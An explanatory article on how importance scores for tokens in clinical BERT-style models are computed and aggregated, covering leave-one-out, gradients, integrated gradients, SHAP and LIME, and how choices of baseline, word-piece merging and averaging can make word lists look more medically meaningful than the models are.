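# Do clinical language models rely on medically meaningful words? Importance scores for tokens and how to check them

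## Clinical language models, tokens and importance scores

Hospitals record much of a patient's care as free text, such as admission notes, nursing notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. A clinical language model is a neural network that uses this text to produce a medically useful output, such as the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A model can predict well even when nobody knows which words its predictions depend on, and some of those words may have little to do with medicine. Researchers therefore compute importance scores (also called attribution or saliency scores), which are numbers for how much the model's output depends on each word or piece of a word. High scores for words like "pneumonia" seem reassuring, but how reassuring they should be depends on how the model processes text and what the scores measure.

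### BERT and its medical descendants

Most of the models in this field descend from BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole passage at once and converts each token into a list of numbers, whereas the generative models behind chatbots produce text one token at a time. Its first training stage, called pretraining, needs no labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the hidden ones from the text on both sides. The network also learns to classify pairs of sentences by whether one followed the other in the original text. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total.

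Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, started from BERT's trained weights and continued the same kind of pretraining on biomedical abstracts from PubMed (4.5 billion words) and, for some versions, on full-text articles from PubMed Central (13.5 billion words). Version 1.1 used only the abstracts and took nearly 23 days to train on eight graphics processors.

None of this text comes from clinical notes. Abstracts have full sentences and spelled-out terms, while ward notes are full of abbreviations and fragments. In 2019, two groups trained models on clinical notes and gave them confusingly similar names. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, pretrained a model on hospital notes and found that it correctly predicted 85.7% of hidden tokens in such notes, against 49.5% for the original BERT. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*,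 trained several models on about 2 million notes, some starting from BERT and some from BioBERT. The version that starts from BioBERT and uses all note types is what later studies usually call BioClinicalBERT. The extra training changes which words the model treats as similar. In BioBERT the nearest neighbours of "discharge" are "admission", "wave" and "sight", whereas in the clinical model they are "disposition", "transfer" and "transferred".

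### The MIMIC records

The notes in both cases came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It covers 38,597 adults admitted between 2001 and 2012 and 7,870 newborns admitted between 2001 and 2008 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The median adult hospital stay is 6.9 days, and a quarter of stays last longer than 11.9 days. Before release, the curators removed names and other identifiers and shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random amount, which preserves the length of each stay. Anyone who completes a course on research ethics and signs a data use agreement can get the data, which largely explains why so many studies use it.

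Two features of MIMIC-III affect how to interpret a list of important words. The data come from a single hospital, a limitation that Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledge, so a model may learn that hospital's phrasing as well as medical information. The dataset also includes both newborns and adults. Huang and colleagues removed the newborns because their notes and readmission patterns differ from those of other patients, but not every study does.

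*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor database, which covers 2008 to 2019 and excludes everyone under 18. MIMIC-IV is much larger, with about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalisations according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on tools for querying it. But its notes include only discharge summaries and radiology reports, so a study that predicts from nursing or progress notes still has to use MIMIC-III.

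### Tokens and word pieces

Before a model of this kind processes a note, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. BioBERT's vocabulary has 28,996 entries. Common words have their own entries, and the tokeniser splits other words into pieces, marking every piece after the first with "##". Lee and colleagues give the example of "Immunoglobulin", which becomes I, ##mm, ##uno, ##g, ##lo, ##bul, ##in.

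*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) explains why such odd splits occur. A vocabulary is built by starting with single characters and merging neighbouring pieces until it reaches a preset size. One common variant always merges the most frequent pair in the training text, while BERT's variant, WordPiece, chooses merges by a likelihood criterion. Either way, the vocabulary depends on the text used to build it, which for BERT was general English. BERT's vocabulary contains "diabetes", "insulin" and "leukemia" as whole words, but BERT splits "hypertension" (hyper, ##tension), "lymphoma" (l, ##ym, ##ph, ##oma) and the overdose treatment "naloxone" (na, ##lo, ##xon, ##e). BioBERT has the same problem because its developers kept BERT's vocabulary to make the two models compatible. Gu and colleagues built a new vocabulary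 from biomedical text, in which all of these terms are single tokens.

This matters because each importance score belongs to a token, which may be only part of a word. A high score for "##xon" is hard to interpret, and a medical dictionary will not list it. The token "##e" can end many unrelated words. Researchers have to decide how to combine the pieces of "naloxone" into one score, or whether to leave them out.

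The models also have a length limit, 512 tokens for BERT and BioBERT. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, simply cut each note off there. Their notes averaged about 400 words, but word pieces push the token count higher, and text beyond the cut cannot influence the prediction however informative it is. Huang and colleagues instead split a patient's notes into n chunks, computed a readmission probability for each, and combined them as

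P = (P_max + P_mean · n/c) / (1 + n/c),

where P_max and P_mean are the highest and the average probability over the chunks and c is a constant they tuned. With c = 2, a highest probability of 0.8 and an average of 0.3, four chunks give 0.47 and twenty give 0.35. The longer the record, the less one alarming chunk counts. For importance scores this means that a word's effect on its own chunk can differ a good deal from its effect on the patient's final risk.

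Newer encoders relax the limit. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, describe one that takes 8,192 tokens.

### Embeddings and fine-tuning

The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in the standard size of BERT). It stores one embedding for each vocabulary entry, so "discharge" has the same stored embedding whether it refers to leaving hospital or to fluid from a wound. The model adds two more lists to this embedding, one encoding the token's position in the text and the other marking which of two text segments it belongs to. Each of twelve layers then updates every position using a weighted mix of all the others, and by the end the two uses of "discharge" can have quite different representations.

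To make predictions, researchers fine-tune the pretrained model: they add a small output layer and train further on labelled examples of one task. The tokeniser places a special marker at the front of every input, and the final list of numbers at that marker, written h, serves as a summary of the whole text. For readmission, Huang and colleagues compute

P(readmitted within 30 days) = σ(W h),

where W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Other tasks need different outputs. Van Aken and colleagues treat length of stay as a choice among four classes (up to 3 days, 3 to 7, 7 to 14, more than 14). Bahadori and Price (2019), in *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks*, fine-tuned BioBERT to predict it as a number of hours. For diagnoses the model of van Aken and colleagues has 1,266 possible codes, any number of which can apply to one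 patient.

Fine-tuning normally adjusts the whole network, including the embeddings, not just the new layer. It compares the output with the label but doesn't check which words produced the output, so a word associated with long hospital stays in the training data can become influential, whatever the reason for the association.

Much larger generative models now exist, and they sometimes do better than encoders. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), a generative model scored a macro F1 of 0.56 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on triage from short ambulance notes, while a recent encoder scored 0.49. But encoders are small and take little compute to train, and research groups keep building them. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and Durieux (2025) pretrained one on 53.5 billion tokens from 20 datasets, partly to avoid depending on a single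 hospital's data.

Researchers also continue to audit clinical language models. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT on notes from 1,956 spine-surgery encounters to predict which patients would go home the next day, and used importance scores to look for suspicious cues. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, did something similar with BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, scored 80,901 tokens for a biomedical encoder that sorts published studies by methodological rigour. This encoder handles research papers rather than patient notes, but the scoring problem is the same.

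### Local and global, signed and absolute

The simplest way to score a word's importance is to remove it and measure how much the model's prediction changes. If a model predicts a stay of 9 days from a note, and 7 days from the same note without the word "ventilator", then "ventilator" scores +2 days. Most methods in use are more elaborate, but they are meant to produce the same kind of number.

A score like this is local, meaning that it applies to one occurrence of a token in one note. The same token can score differently elsewhere because its neighbours and position differ. The score is also signed, positive if the token raises the output and negative if it lowers it. A higher output means more hours or days when the model predicts length of stay, and a higher probability that a study is rigorous in Zhou and colleagues' classifier. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that scores are neither probabilities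 nor clinical effect sizes. For example, a score of +2 days for "ventilator" does not measure how much longer ventilated patients stay.

A global score is one number for a vocabulary entry across a whole dataset. The obvious way to get one is to average the local scores s₁ to s_N of the token's N occurrences, either with their signs or without:

signed mean = (s₁ + … + s_N) / N  
absolute mean = (|s₁| + … + |s_N|) / N

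Averaging signed scores can hide a word's influence. Suppose "stable" lowers the predicted stay by 2 days in one note and raises it by 2 in another, where the full phrase is "not yet stable". The signed mean is 0, which on its own would suggest that the model ignores the word. The absolute mean is 2, which shows that the model uses the word but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde report both means and analyze only tokens that occur at least 10 times, because averages over a handful of cases are unreliable.

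Bahadori and Price get a global score without averaging. For each vocabulary entry, they learn a number between 0 and 1, the MIND score, that shrinks the token's embedding wherever it occurs while keeping predictions nearly unchanged. A token whose embedding can shrink to almost nothing gets a score near 0. The score has no sign, so a high value for "premature" shows that the model is sensitive to the word but doesn't show whether the word lengthens or shortens the predicted stay. In their experiment on clinical notes, tokens in a medical dictionary scored somewhat higher on average than tokens overall.

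### Three questions that get run together

It is tempting to go straight from "the top words are medical" to "the model works properly". That step skips over several distinct questions.

One question is whether importance scores describe the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the prediction. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Asking doctors whether the highlighted words make sense measures only plausibility, because the doctors cannot see the model's computation.

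An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to what the model computed. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model itself, using indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

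Whether a model should rely on a word depends on the task and on when the text was written, and neither an importance score nor a dictionary can settle this. Cho and colleagues found that their model relied on "discharge" and "dc" (short for discharge), which are clinical terms but can record a decision that staff had already made.

An invented example shows how the answers come apart. A model forecasts length of stay from a note that a doctor writes on the first day, the 2nd of the month:

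*Lives alone. Fever, cough. Pneumonia on chest film. Rehab bed booked for the 14th.*

The forecast is 12 days. For simplicity, suppose that removing a word shows exactly how much the model depends on it, and that a scoring method called A produces the scores in the third column.

| Word | Fall in forecast without the word (days) | Method A's score (days) | Looks medical? | Fair evidence for an early forecast? |
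| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.2 | 5.0 | Yes | Yes |
| alone | 2.0 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Rehab | 6.0 | 0.5 | Yes | Doubtful |

Method A is plausible but unfaithful because it ranks "Pneumonia" highest, as a doctor would expect, although removing the word hardly changes the forecast. A faithful method would rank "Rehab" highest. That word also looks medical, but the booking already reflects somebody's estimate of when the patient will leave, so the model is mostly repeating a plan. This may be fine if the hospital only wants to know how many beds will be free next week, but not if it wants an independent early warning. The word "alone" would fail a dictionary check, but it is reasonable for the model to rely on it, since a patient with nobody at home often cannot leave as early.

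A reviewer who saw only method A's scores would find "Pneumonia" at the top and approve the model. The reviewer would be right that the word is medically meaningful, but the model barely uses it.

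## Scoring the words of a single note

The invented example above treated the effect of removing a word as its true importance to the model. This works when each word affects the prediction independently, but words in clinical notes often act together, as in "no pneumonia". Different methods then give different scores, and a tiny artificial model can show why.

Let a = 1 if a note contains "no" and 0 if it doesn't, let b do the same for "pneumonia", and let the model's output be

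F = b − ab.

The model outputs 1 for "pneumonia" alone and 0 for "no pneumonia", "no" alone and an empty note, so it handles the negation correctly. Values of a or b between 0 and 1 represent an embedding shrunk part of the way to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, gives the original version of this example, in which the output is the product of two inputs.

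The prediction alone does not determine which scores are right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a note with 400 tokens needs 400 scores but has only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method adds assumptions to select one set.

### Leaving out one word

Leave-one-out is the usual name for the removal method of the previous section. The score of word i in a note x is

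s_i = F(x) − F(x without word i).

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to whole phrases, to single numbers in an embedding and to units inside the network. Researchers can also measure the effect as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over a dataset, as in *Sequential Interpretability* (2020).

In the toy model, removing "pneumonia" leaves "no", and the output stays at 0, so "pneumonia" scores 0. Removing "no" leaves "pneumonia", and the output rises from 0 to 1, so "no" scores 0 − 1 = −1.

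Leave-one-out scoring of a 400-token note takes 401 runs of the model, one for the full note and one with each token removed. The scores depend most on how the token is removed. Deleting it moves every later token up one position. Replacing it with a padding or mask token keeps the positions but produces a text that no clinician would write, and setting its embedding to zero produces an input that corresponds to no text. Repetition can also hide a word's importance. If a note mentions pneumonia twice and one mention is enough for the model's prediction, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0.

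### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes by a tiny amount. Tokens cannot change by tiny amounts, but the numbers in their embeddings can. Write e_ij for the jth of the 768 numbers in token i's embedding. The method called gradient times input scores the token as

s_i = Σ_j e_ij × ∂F/∂e_ij.

This method needs the least computation of those here, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network score every token. In the toy model, the gradient for b is 1 − a, which is 0 when "no" is present, and the gradient for a is −b, which is −1, so "pneumonia" again scores 0 and "no" scores −1. These scores match leave-one-out because F is linear in each word when the other is held fixed, which is not true of BERT.

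The main weakness is that a gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the note, and the output may already have levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. Gradient times input therefore makes a decisive input look almost irrelevant.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline input e′, moves in a straight line to the real input e, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

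s_i = Σ_j (e_ij − e′_ij) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_ij dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real note. The sum over j adds up the 768 embedding dimensions to give one signed score per token. The scores then have a property called completeness:

Σ_i s_i = F(e) − F(e′).

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction for the note and the prediction for the baseline. In the toy model with an empty baseline, both words fade in together, so a = b = α. The gradient for "pneumonia" is 1 − α, which averages +1/2 along the path, and the gradient for "no" is −α, which averages −1/2. These averages sum to 0, which matches the difference in predictions because the model outputs 0 both for an empty note and for "no pneumonia".

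Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far from that total. With their formula, m steps in the toy model give 1/2 − 1/(2m) for "pneumonia" and −1/2 − 1/(2m) for "no". Fifty steps therefore give 0.49 and −0.51, while a single step gives 0 and −1, the same scores as gradient times input.

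### Choosing a baseline and an output

Adding steps brings the scores closer to fixed values, which depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the toy model is "pneumonia" instead of an empty note, only the variable a changes along the path, and integrated gradients assign −1 to "no" and 0 to "pneumonia".

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance, though they acknowledge that it is not a valid input. In their translation example, they kept the markers at the start and end of the sentence and zeroed everything else. A common alternative for BERT is a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length. Sarpong and Commey report that switching between a zero baseline and an average baseline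 can reverse the sign of most scores, and they want researchers to state the baseline in every study.

Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. This is often possible when the model predicts a probability. A length-of-stay model, however, forecasts some stay even for an empty note. If it forecasts 6 days for the baseline and 9 for the real note, the scores add up to only the 3-day difference.

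Researchers must also decide which output to explain. In the readmission formula P = σ(Wh), they can score words by their effect on P or on Wh, the number that σ converts into a probability. When P is 0.99, the gradient of P is only about a hundredth of the gradient of Wh. For gradient times input, this shrinks every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking. The factor varies along the path used by integrated gradients, so the ranking can change with that method.

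### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the words are the players. Imagine adding the words to an empty note one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the output changes as each one arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

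The sum covers every set S of the other words, n is the number of words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

The two words in the toy model can be added in either order. If "no" is added first, neither word changes the output. If "pneumonia" is added first, it raises the output by 1, and "no" then lowers it by 1. The averages are +1/2 for "pneumonia" and −1/2 for "no", the same as for integrated gradients with an empty baseline.

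Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

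Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They proved that, for a given v, these are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the whole output, missing words score zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. But v still has to be chosen, and they define v(S) as the model's average output over what the missing words might have been, given the words present. This average is hard to compute, so practical versions often treat words as independent or insert a mask token. Many of the resulting texts are unlike any real note, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this distorts the scores.

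Exact calculation requires 2^n runs for a note of n words, or about 10^120 for 400 words. Sampling random orders is feasible but still takes many runs, about 400 for each order and about 40,000 for 100 orders.

The SHAP software library offers an approximation that suits text better. Its partition explainer arranges the note as a tree of nested chunks, divides credit between the largest chunks, and then divides each chunk's share among its parts. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that takes the grouping into account. They equal ordinary Shapley values if the model is linear; otherwise the grouping can affect the scores. The user limits the number of model runs. According to the documentation for SHAP's *Partition explainer*, when that limit is low, the algorithm often leaves credit on a whole chunk. Equal scores across a phrase may therefore mean only that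 the algorithm reached the limit before it separated the words.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single note. It creates many copies of the note with random sets of words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression. If z records which words are present in a copy (z_i = 1 or 0), LIME looks for

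g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i

that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is now a width that controls how quickly the weight π falls as more words are removed. The coefficient w_i is the word's score. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only K words to have nonzero scores, so a word may score zero only because it was not among the K selected. The text version also treats a note as a bag of words, so all occurrences of "stable" in the note share one score.

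Changing only the width can change the scores. If LIME gives equal weight to all four possible versions of "no pneumonia" (with both words, either one or neither), the coefficients are +1/2 for "pneumonia" and −1/2 for "no". With an intercept of 1/4, the fit predicts 1/4 for the full phrase, but the model outputs 0. As the width shrinks, the empty version loses its influence and the coefficients approach 0 and −1, which are the leave-one-out scores.

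Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values but that a different weighting does. If a copy keeps k of the n words, its weight is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words. This gives heavy weight to copies that keep nearly all or almost none of the words, whereas LIME usually gives the most weight to copies that keep most of the words.

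Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing example, which would mean 5,000 forward passes per note for a clinical BERT. The samples are random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the note.

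### Different questions, different answers

| Method | "pneumonia" | "no" | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | What changes if this word disappears and the other stays? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −1 | How strongly does the output respond to this embedding at the note as written? |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | +1/2 | −1/2 | How much does this word contribute as all the words fade in together? |
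| Shapley values | +1/2 | −1/2 | How much does this word add on average when words arrive in random order? |

All four calculations are correct. The first row shows whether deleting "pneumonia" would change this forecast. The last two rows are more informative about whether the model has learned that "pneumonia" raises the output unless another word cancels it. None of the methods shows directly that the two words work as a unit. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share underlying choices, such as the baseline.

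Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can serve as importance scores. These weights set how much each position draws on the others within a layer, and they are convenient because the model already computes them. However, very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction, and tokens also influence the output by other routes. Some researchers still defend attention as one plausible explanation among several.

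### From word pieces to words

On a BERT model, these methods often produce scores for word pieces, which analysts have to combine into a score for each word. Suppose the four pieces of "naloxone" (na, ##lo, ##xon, ##e) score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1, and "insulin", which is a single token, scores 0.5. The sum for "naloxone" is 0.8, the mean is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.6. "Naloxone" ranks above "insulin" by sum or maximum but well below it by mean.

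Of the three, only the sum preserves completeness, and it suits a reader who wants each word's share of the prediction. The mean dilutes a high-scoring piece among its neighbours, which disadvantages the many medical terms that BERT splits. The maximum ignores negative pieces and gives words with more pieces more chances of a high value. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values can avoid the problem by removing all the pieces of a word together. The word's score then need not equal the sum of its pieces' separate scores, but removing them together avoids testing fragments such as "na ##lo ##e".

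The signs of the scores need the same care. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) used integrated gradients on a model that picks the underlying cause of death from a death certificate. They kept the signs, showing positive words in green and negative ones in red, and reported the total. On one certificate "prostate" scored higher than "malignant neoplasm", which makes sense because many cancer codes share the phrase "malignant neoplasm". They also normalised the scores before combining them into word scores, and after this kind of rescaling the total generally no longer equals the difference in prediction.

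### A recipe from a kidney tumour study

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, built a model that predicts whether a kidney tumour is malignant from report text and other patient data. Their cohort had 967 patients. To find the influential words, they did the following:

1. They computed layer integrated gradients with 50 steps, using the predicted probability as the output. "Layer" means that the path runs through the embeddings, since the vocabulary numbers that identify tokens cannot change gradually.
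2. For each token, they took the absolute value of the contribution from every embedding dimension and added these up.
3. They joined word pieces into words and averaged the pieces' scores.
4. They dropped words of one or two characters.
5. They kept the 15 highest-scoring words in each report, averaged each word's scores across reports, and then averaged over five versions of the model.

The highest-scoring words included "greater", "irregularly" and "huge". These look sensible for a tumour model, but the method removes much of what a reader needs to interpret them.

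Step 2 removes the signs, yet Fan and colleagues describe larger scores as stronger positive contributions. Their examples of high-impact words include "unchanged" and "simple", from a report on benign cysts that the model correctly classified as benign. These words may well have lowered the predicted risk. Taking absolute values before adding also inflates some scores. If one dimension contributes +0.5 and another −0.5, the token's net contribution is 0, but its score is 1.

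Step 4 drops "no" and "cm". It probably also drops most measurements, because BERT's tokeniser splits "2.3 cm" into "2", ".", "3" and "cm", none of which has more than two characters. Lesion size ranked first when Fan and colleagues scored the tumour characteristics they had extracted from the reports. The text part of the model could therefore rely heavily on size without size appearing in the word list.

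Step 5 favours words that score high only occasionally. If a word reaches the top 15 in one report and scores near zero in forty others, its average includes only the score from that one report.

Such filters are not unusual. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) excluded numbers, tokens of one or two characters, and common words such as "with" from their list of words that predict death in hospital. They thought the common words could do little to distinguish patients. Even if that is so, a high score for "with" would be a finding about the model. Removing such words makes any list look more medical, whatever the model relies on.

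For "no pneumonia" in the toy model, the kidney recipe starts from the integrated-gradients scores of +1/2 and −1/2. Taking absolute values makes both scores 1/2, and the length filter then deletes "no". The published list would contain only "pneumonia", with a score of 1/2, even though the model's output for this note is 0.

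## Giving every word in the vocabulary one score

The word list in the kidney tumour study ranks words by a global score. Researchers can get such scores by combining local scores from many notes, as Fan and colleagues did, or by learning one number per vocabulary entry directly, as Bahadori and Price did with MIND. The choices they make with either method can move a word from the top of the list to the bottom.

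### Combining local scores

In this invented example, four words have the following local scores, in days, in a length-of-stay model:

| Word | Local scores | Absolute sum | Signed sum | Absolute mean | Signed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | +0.02 in 600 places, −0.02 in 400 | 20 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| stable | −0.4 in 24 places, +0.4 in 16 | 16 | −3.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| ventilator | +0.6 in 20 places | 12 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
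| snowmobile | +1.5 in 1 place | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any of the four words can rank first, depending on the scoring method. "The" has the largest absolute sum, "ventilator" the largest signed sum, and "snowmobile" the largest mean, signed or absolute. If the analyst uses the absolute mean but drops words with fewer than 10 occurrences, "ventilator" ranks first, and if the minimum is raised to 30, "stable" ranks first.

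A sum grows with the number of occurrences, so a word that barely affects any single prediction can reach the top of the ranking through repetition. Local scores are also noisy, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) points out that noise alone can add up to a high total for a word like "the". Dividing by the number of occurrences removes that advantage but can favor rare words, because a word that occurs once keeps whatever score it received there. The 1.5 days for "snowmobile" may have more to do with the rest of that patient's note than with the word.

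*TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing language models by topic, covers both options with one formula:

global score = C × (|s₁| + … + |s_N|).

Setting C = 1 gives the absolute sum, and C = 1/N gives the absolute mean. An intermediate choice, such as C = 1/√N, changes the invented scores to 2.7 for "ventilator", 2.5 for "stable", 1.5 for "snowmobile" and 0.6 for "the". That order is more plausible, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

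One way to compare the options is to remove the top-ranked words from documents and measure how much the predictions change. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) did this with LIME scores for two classifiers. One sorted 3,000 review sentences into positive and negative, and the other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They first tested the global score that LIME's developers had proposed, the square root of the absolute sum, which ranks words exactly as the absolute sum does. Removing words in that order changed the predictions only slightly more than removing random words, and the first few removals had no more effect than random ones. Ranking by the absolute mean did clearly better on both tasks.

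The mean works less well when there are many classes, because a word that matters greatly for one topic and little for the others gets a middling score. For the newsgroup posts, van der Linden and colleagues got better results by taking the sum and reducing it for words whose importance was spread over many topics. They expect regression tasks, such as predicting length of stay in hours, to need different formulas. They also question whether scores from different documents are comparable, since a score's size depends partly on how many words the importance is divided among. A score of 0.5 in a 20-word note may not mean the same as 0.5 in a 400-word note.

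Mor and colleagues tried to correct for frequency and rarity together. They worked with anchors, which are words that usually keep the classifier's decision in place while other words in the document change at random. Their global score is

(1/α) × (the word's share of all anchor occurrences) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all other occurrences),

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine rather than noise. Take α = 0.5. If "the" makes up 2% of anchors and 6% of other occurrences, it scores 2 × 2% − 6% = −2%. If "ventilator" makes up 1% and 0.1%, it scores 1.9%. A word that occurs once, as one anchor among 10,000, scores only 0.02%. On a spam-detection task, the words that this formula selected had more effect on predictions than those selected by the sum or the mean.

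### Rare words, signs and subgroups

Most analysts deal with rare words more bluntly, by setting a minimum count. Zhou and colleagues had 6,369 distinct tokens in their sample of 200 research papers, but only 1,073 occurred at least 10 times and 87 at least 100 times. Without a minimum, the top tokens for SHAP and integrated gradients included study-design terms, years and topics. With a minimum of 10, they included "cohort", "pilot" and "randomly", which fit a classifier of methodological rigour. The minimum made the list more coherent without changing the model, but it excluded 83% of the vocabulary. In hospital notes, it would also exclude the names of rare diseases, which may strongly affect predictions for a few patients.

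An analyst can also reduce the scores of rare tokens instead of dropping them. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a BERT-style model whose tokens are diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results rather than words. The adjustment makes rare tokens less likely to score high by chance, but it also mixes how strongly the model responds to a token with how much data the analyst has about it. Reporting each token's unadjusted mean score next to its count keeps the two separate.

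Averaging signed scores separately for each diagnosis keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Lu, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Building a trustworthy AI differential diagnosis application*, studied a model that distinguishes Crohn's disease from intestinal tuberculosis using the endoscopy reports of 1,271 patients. They computed signed integrated-gradients scores for words and short phrases and kept the 50 whose scores varied most across reports. They then tested whether each one's mean score differed between the two diseases, correcting for multiple tests. This test would show a difference for a phrase with opposite effects in the two groups, even though its overall average would be close to zero.

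The absolute mean is still the usual default. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used it somewhere in their work. Some knew that it can hide rare but influential features. The researchers suggest adding other summaries, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest signed score. In the invented table, the range is 0.8 for "stable", 0.04 for "the" and 0 for "ventilator", whose effect never varies. When seven of the developers saw several rankings side by side, they became less certain that they understood the model. This is arguably an improvement, since a single ranking had made the model look simpler than it was.

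A global average can also hide differences between groups of documents. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (2025) studies a detector of machine-generated text in dialogues. In tests that again measured the effect of removing words, separate word lists for each kind of utterance predicted the detector's behaviour better than one list for the whole dataset. Nursing notes and radiology reports may differ from each other at least as much as those kinds of utterance do.

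*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a system that flags patients whose records suggest they should have an HIV test and passes unusual records to a human. In 17 unusual records, the most influential words included "esquizoafectivo" (schizoaffective) and "vulvovaginitis", which had scored close to zero in the validation data. A list of scores averaged over the validation data would not have shown that these words could be influential.

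A model can depend on a feature even if that feature's score is zero throughout a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because the SHAP calculation combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another, which produces points off the ring. The function's values at those points can cancel out the first feature's effect on the ring.

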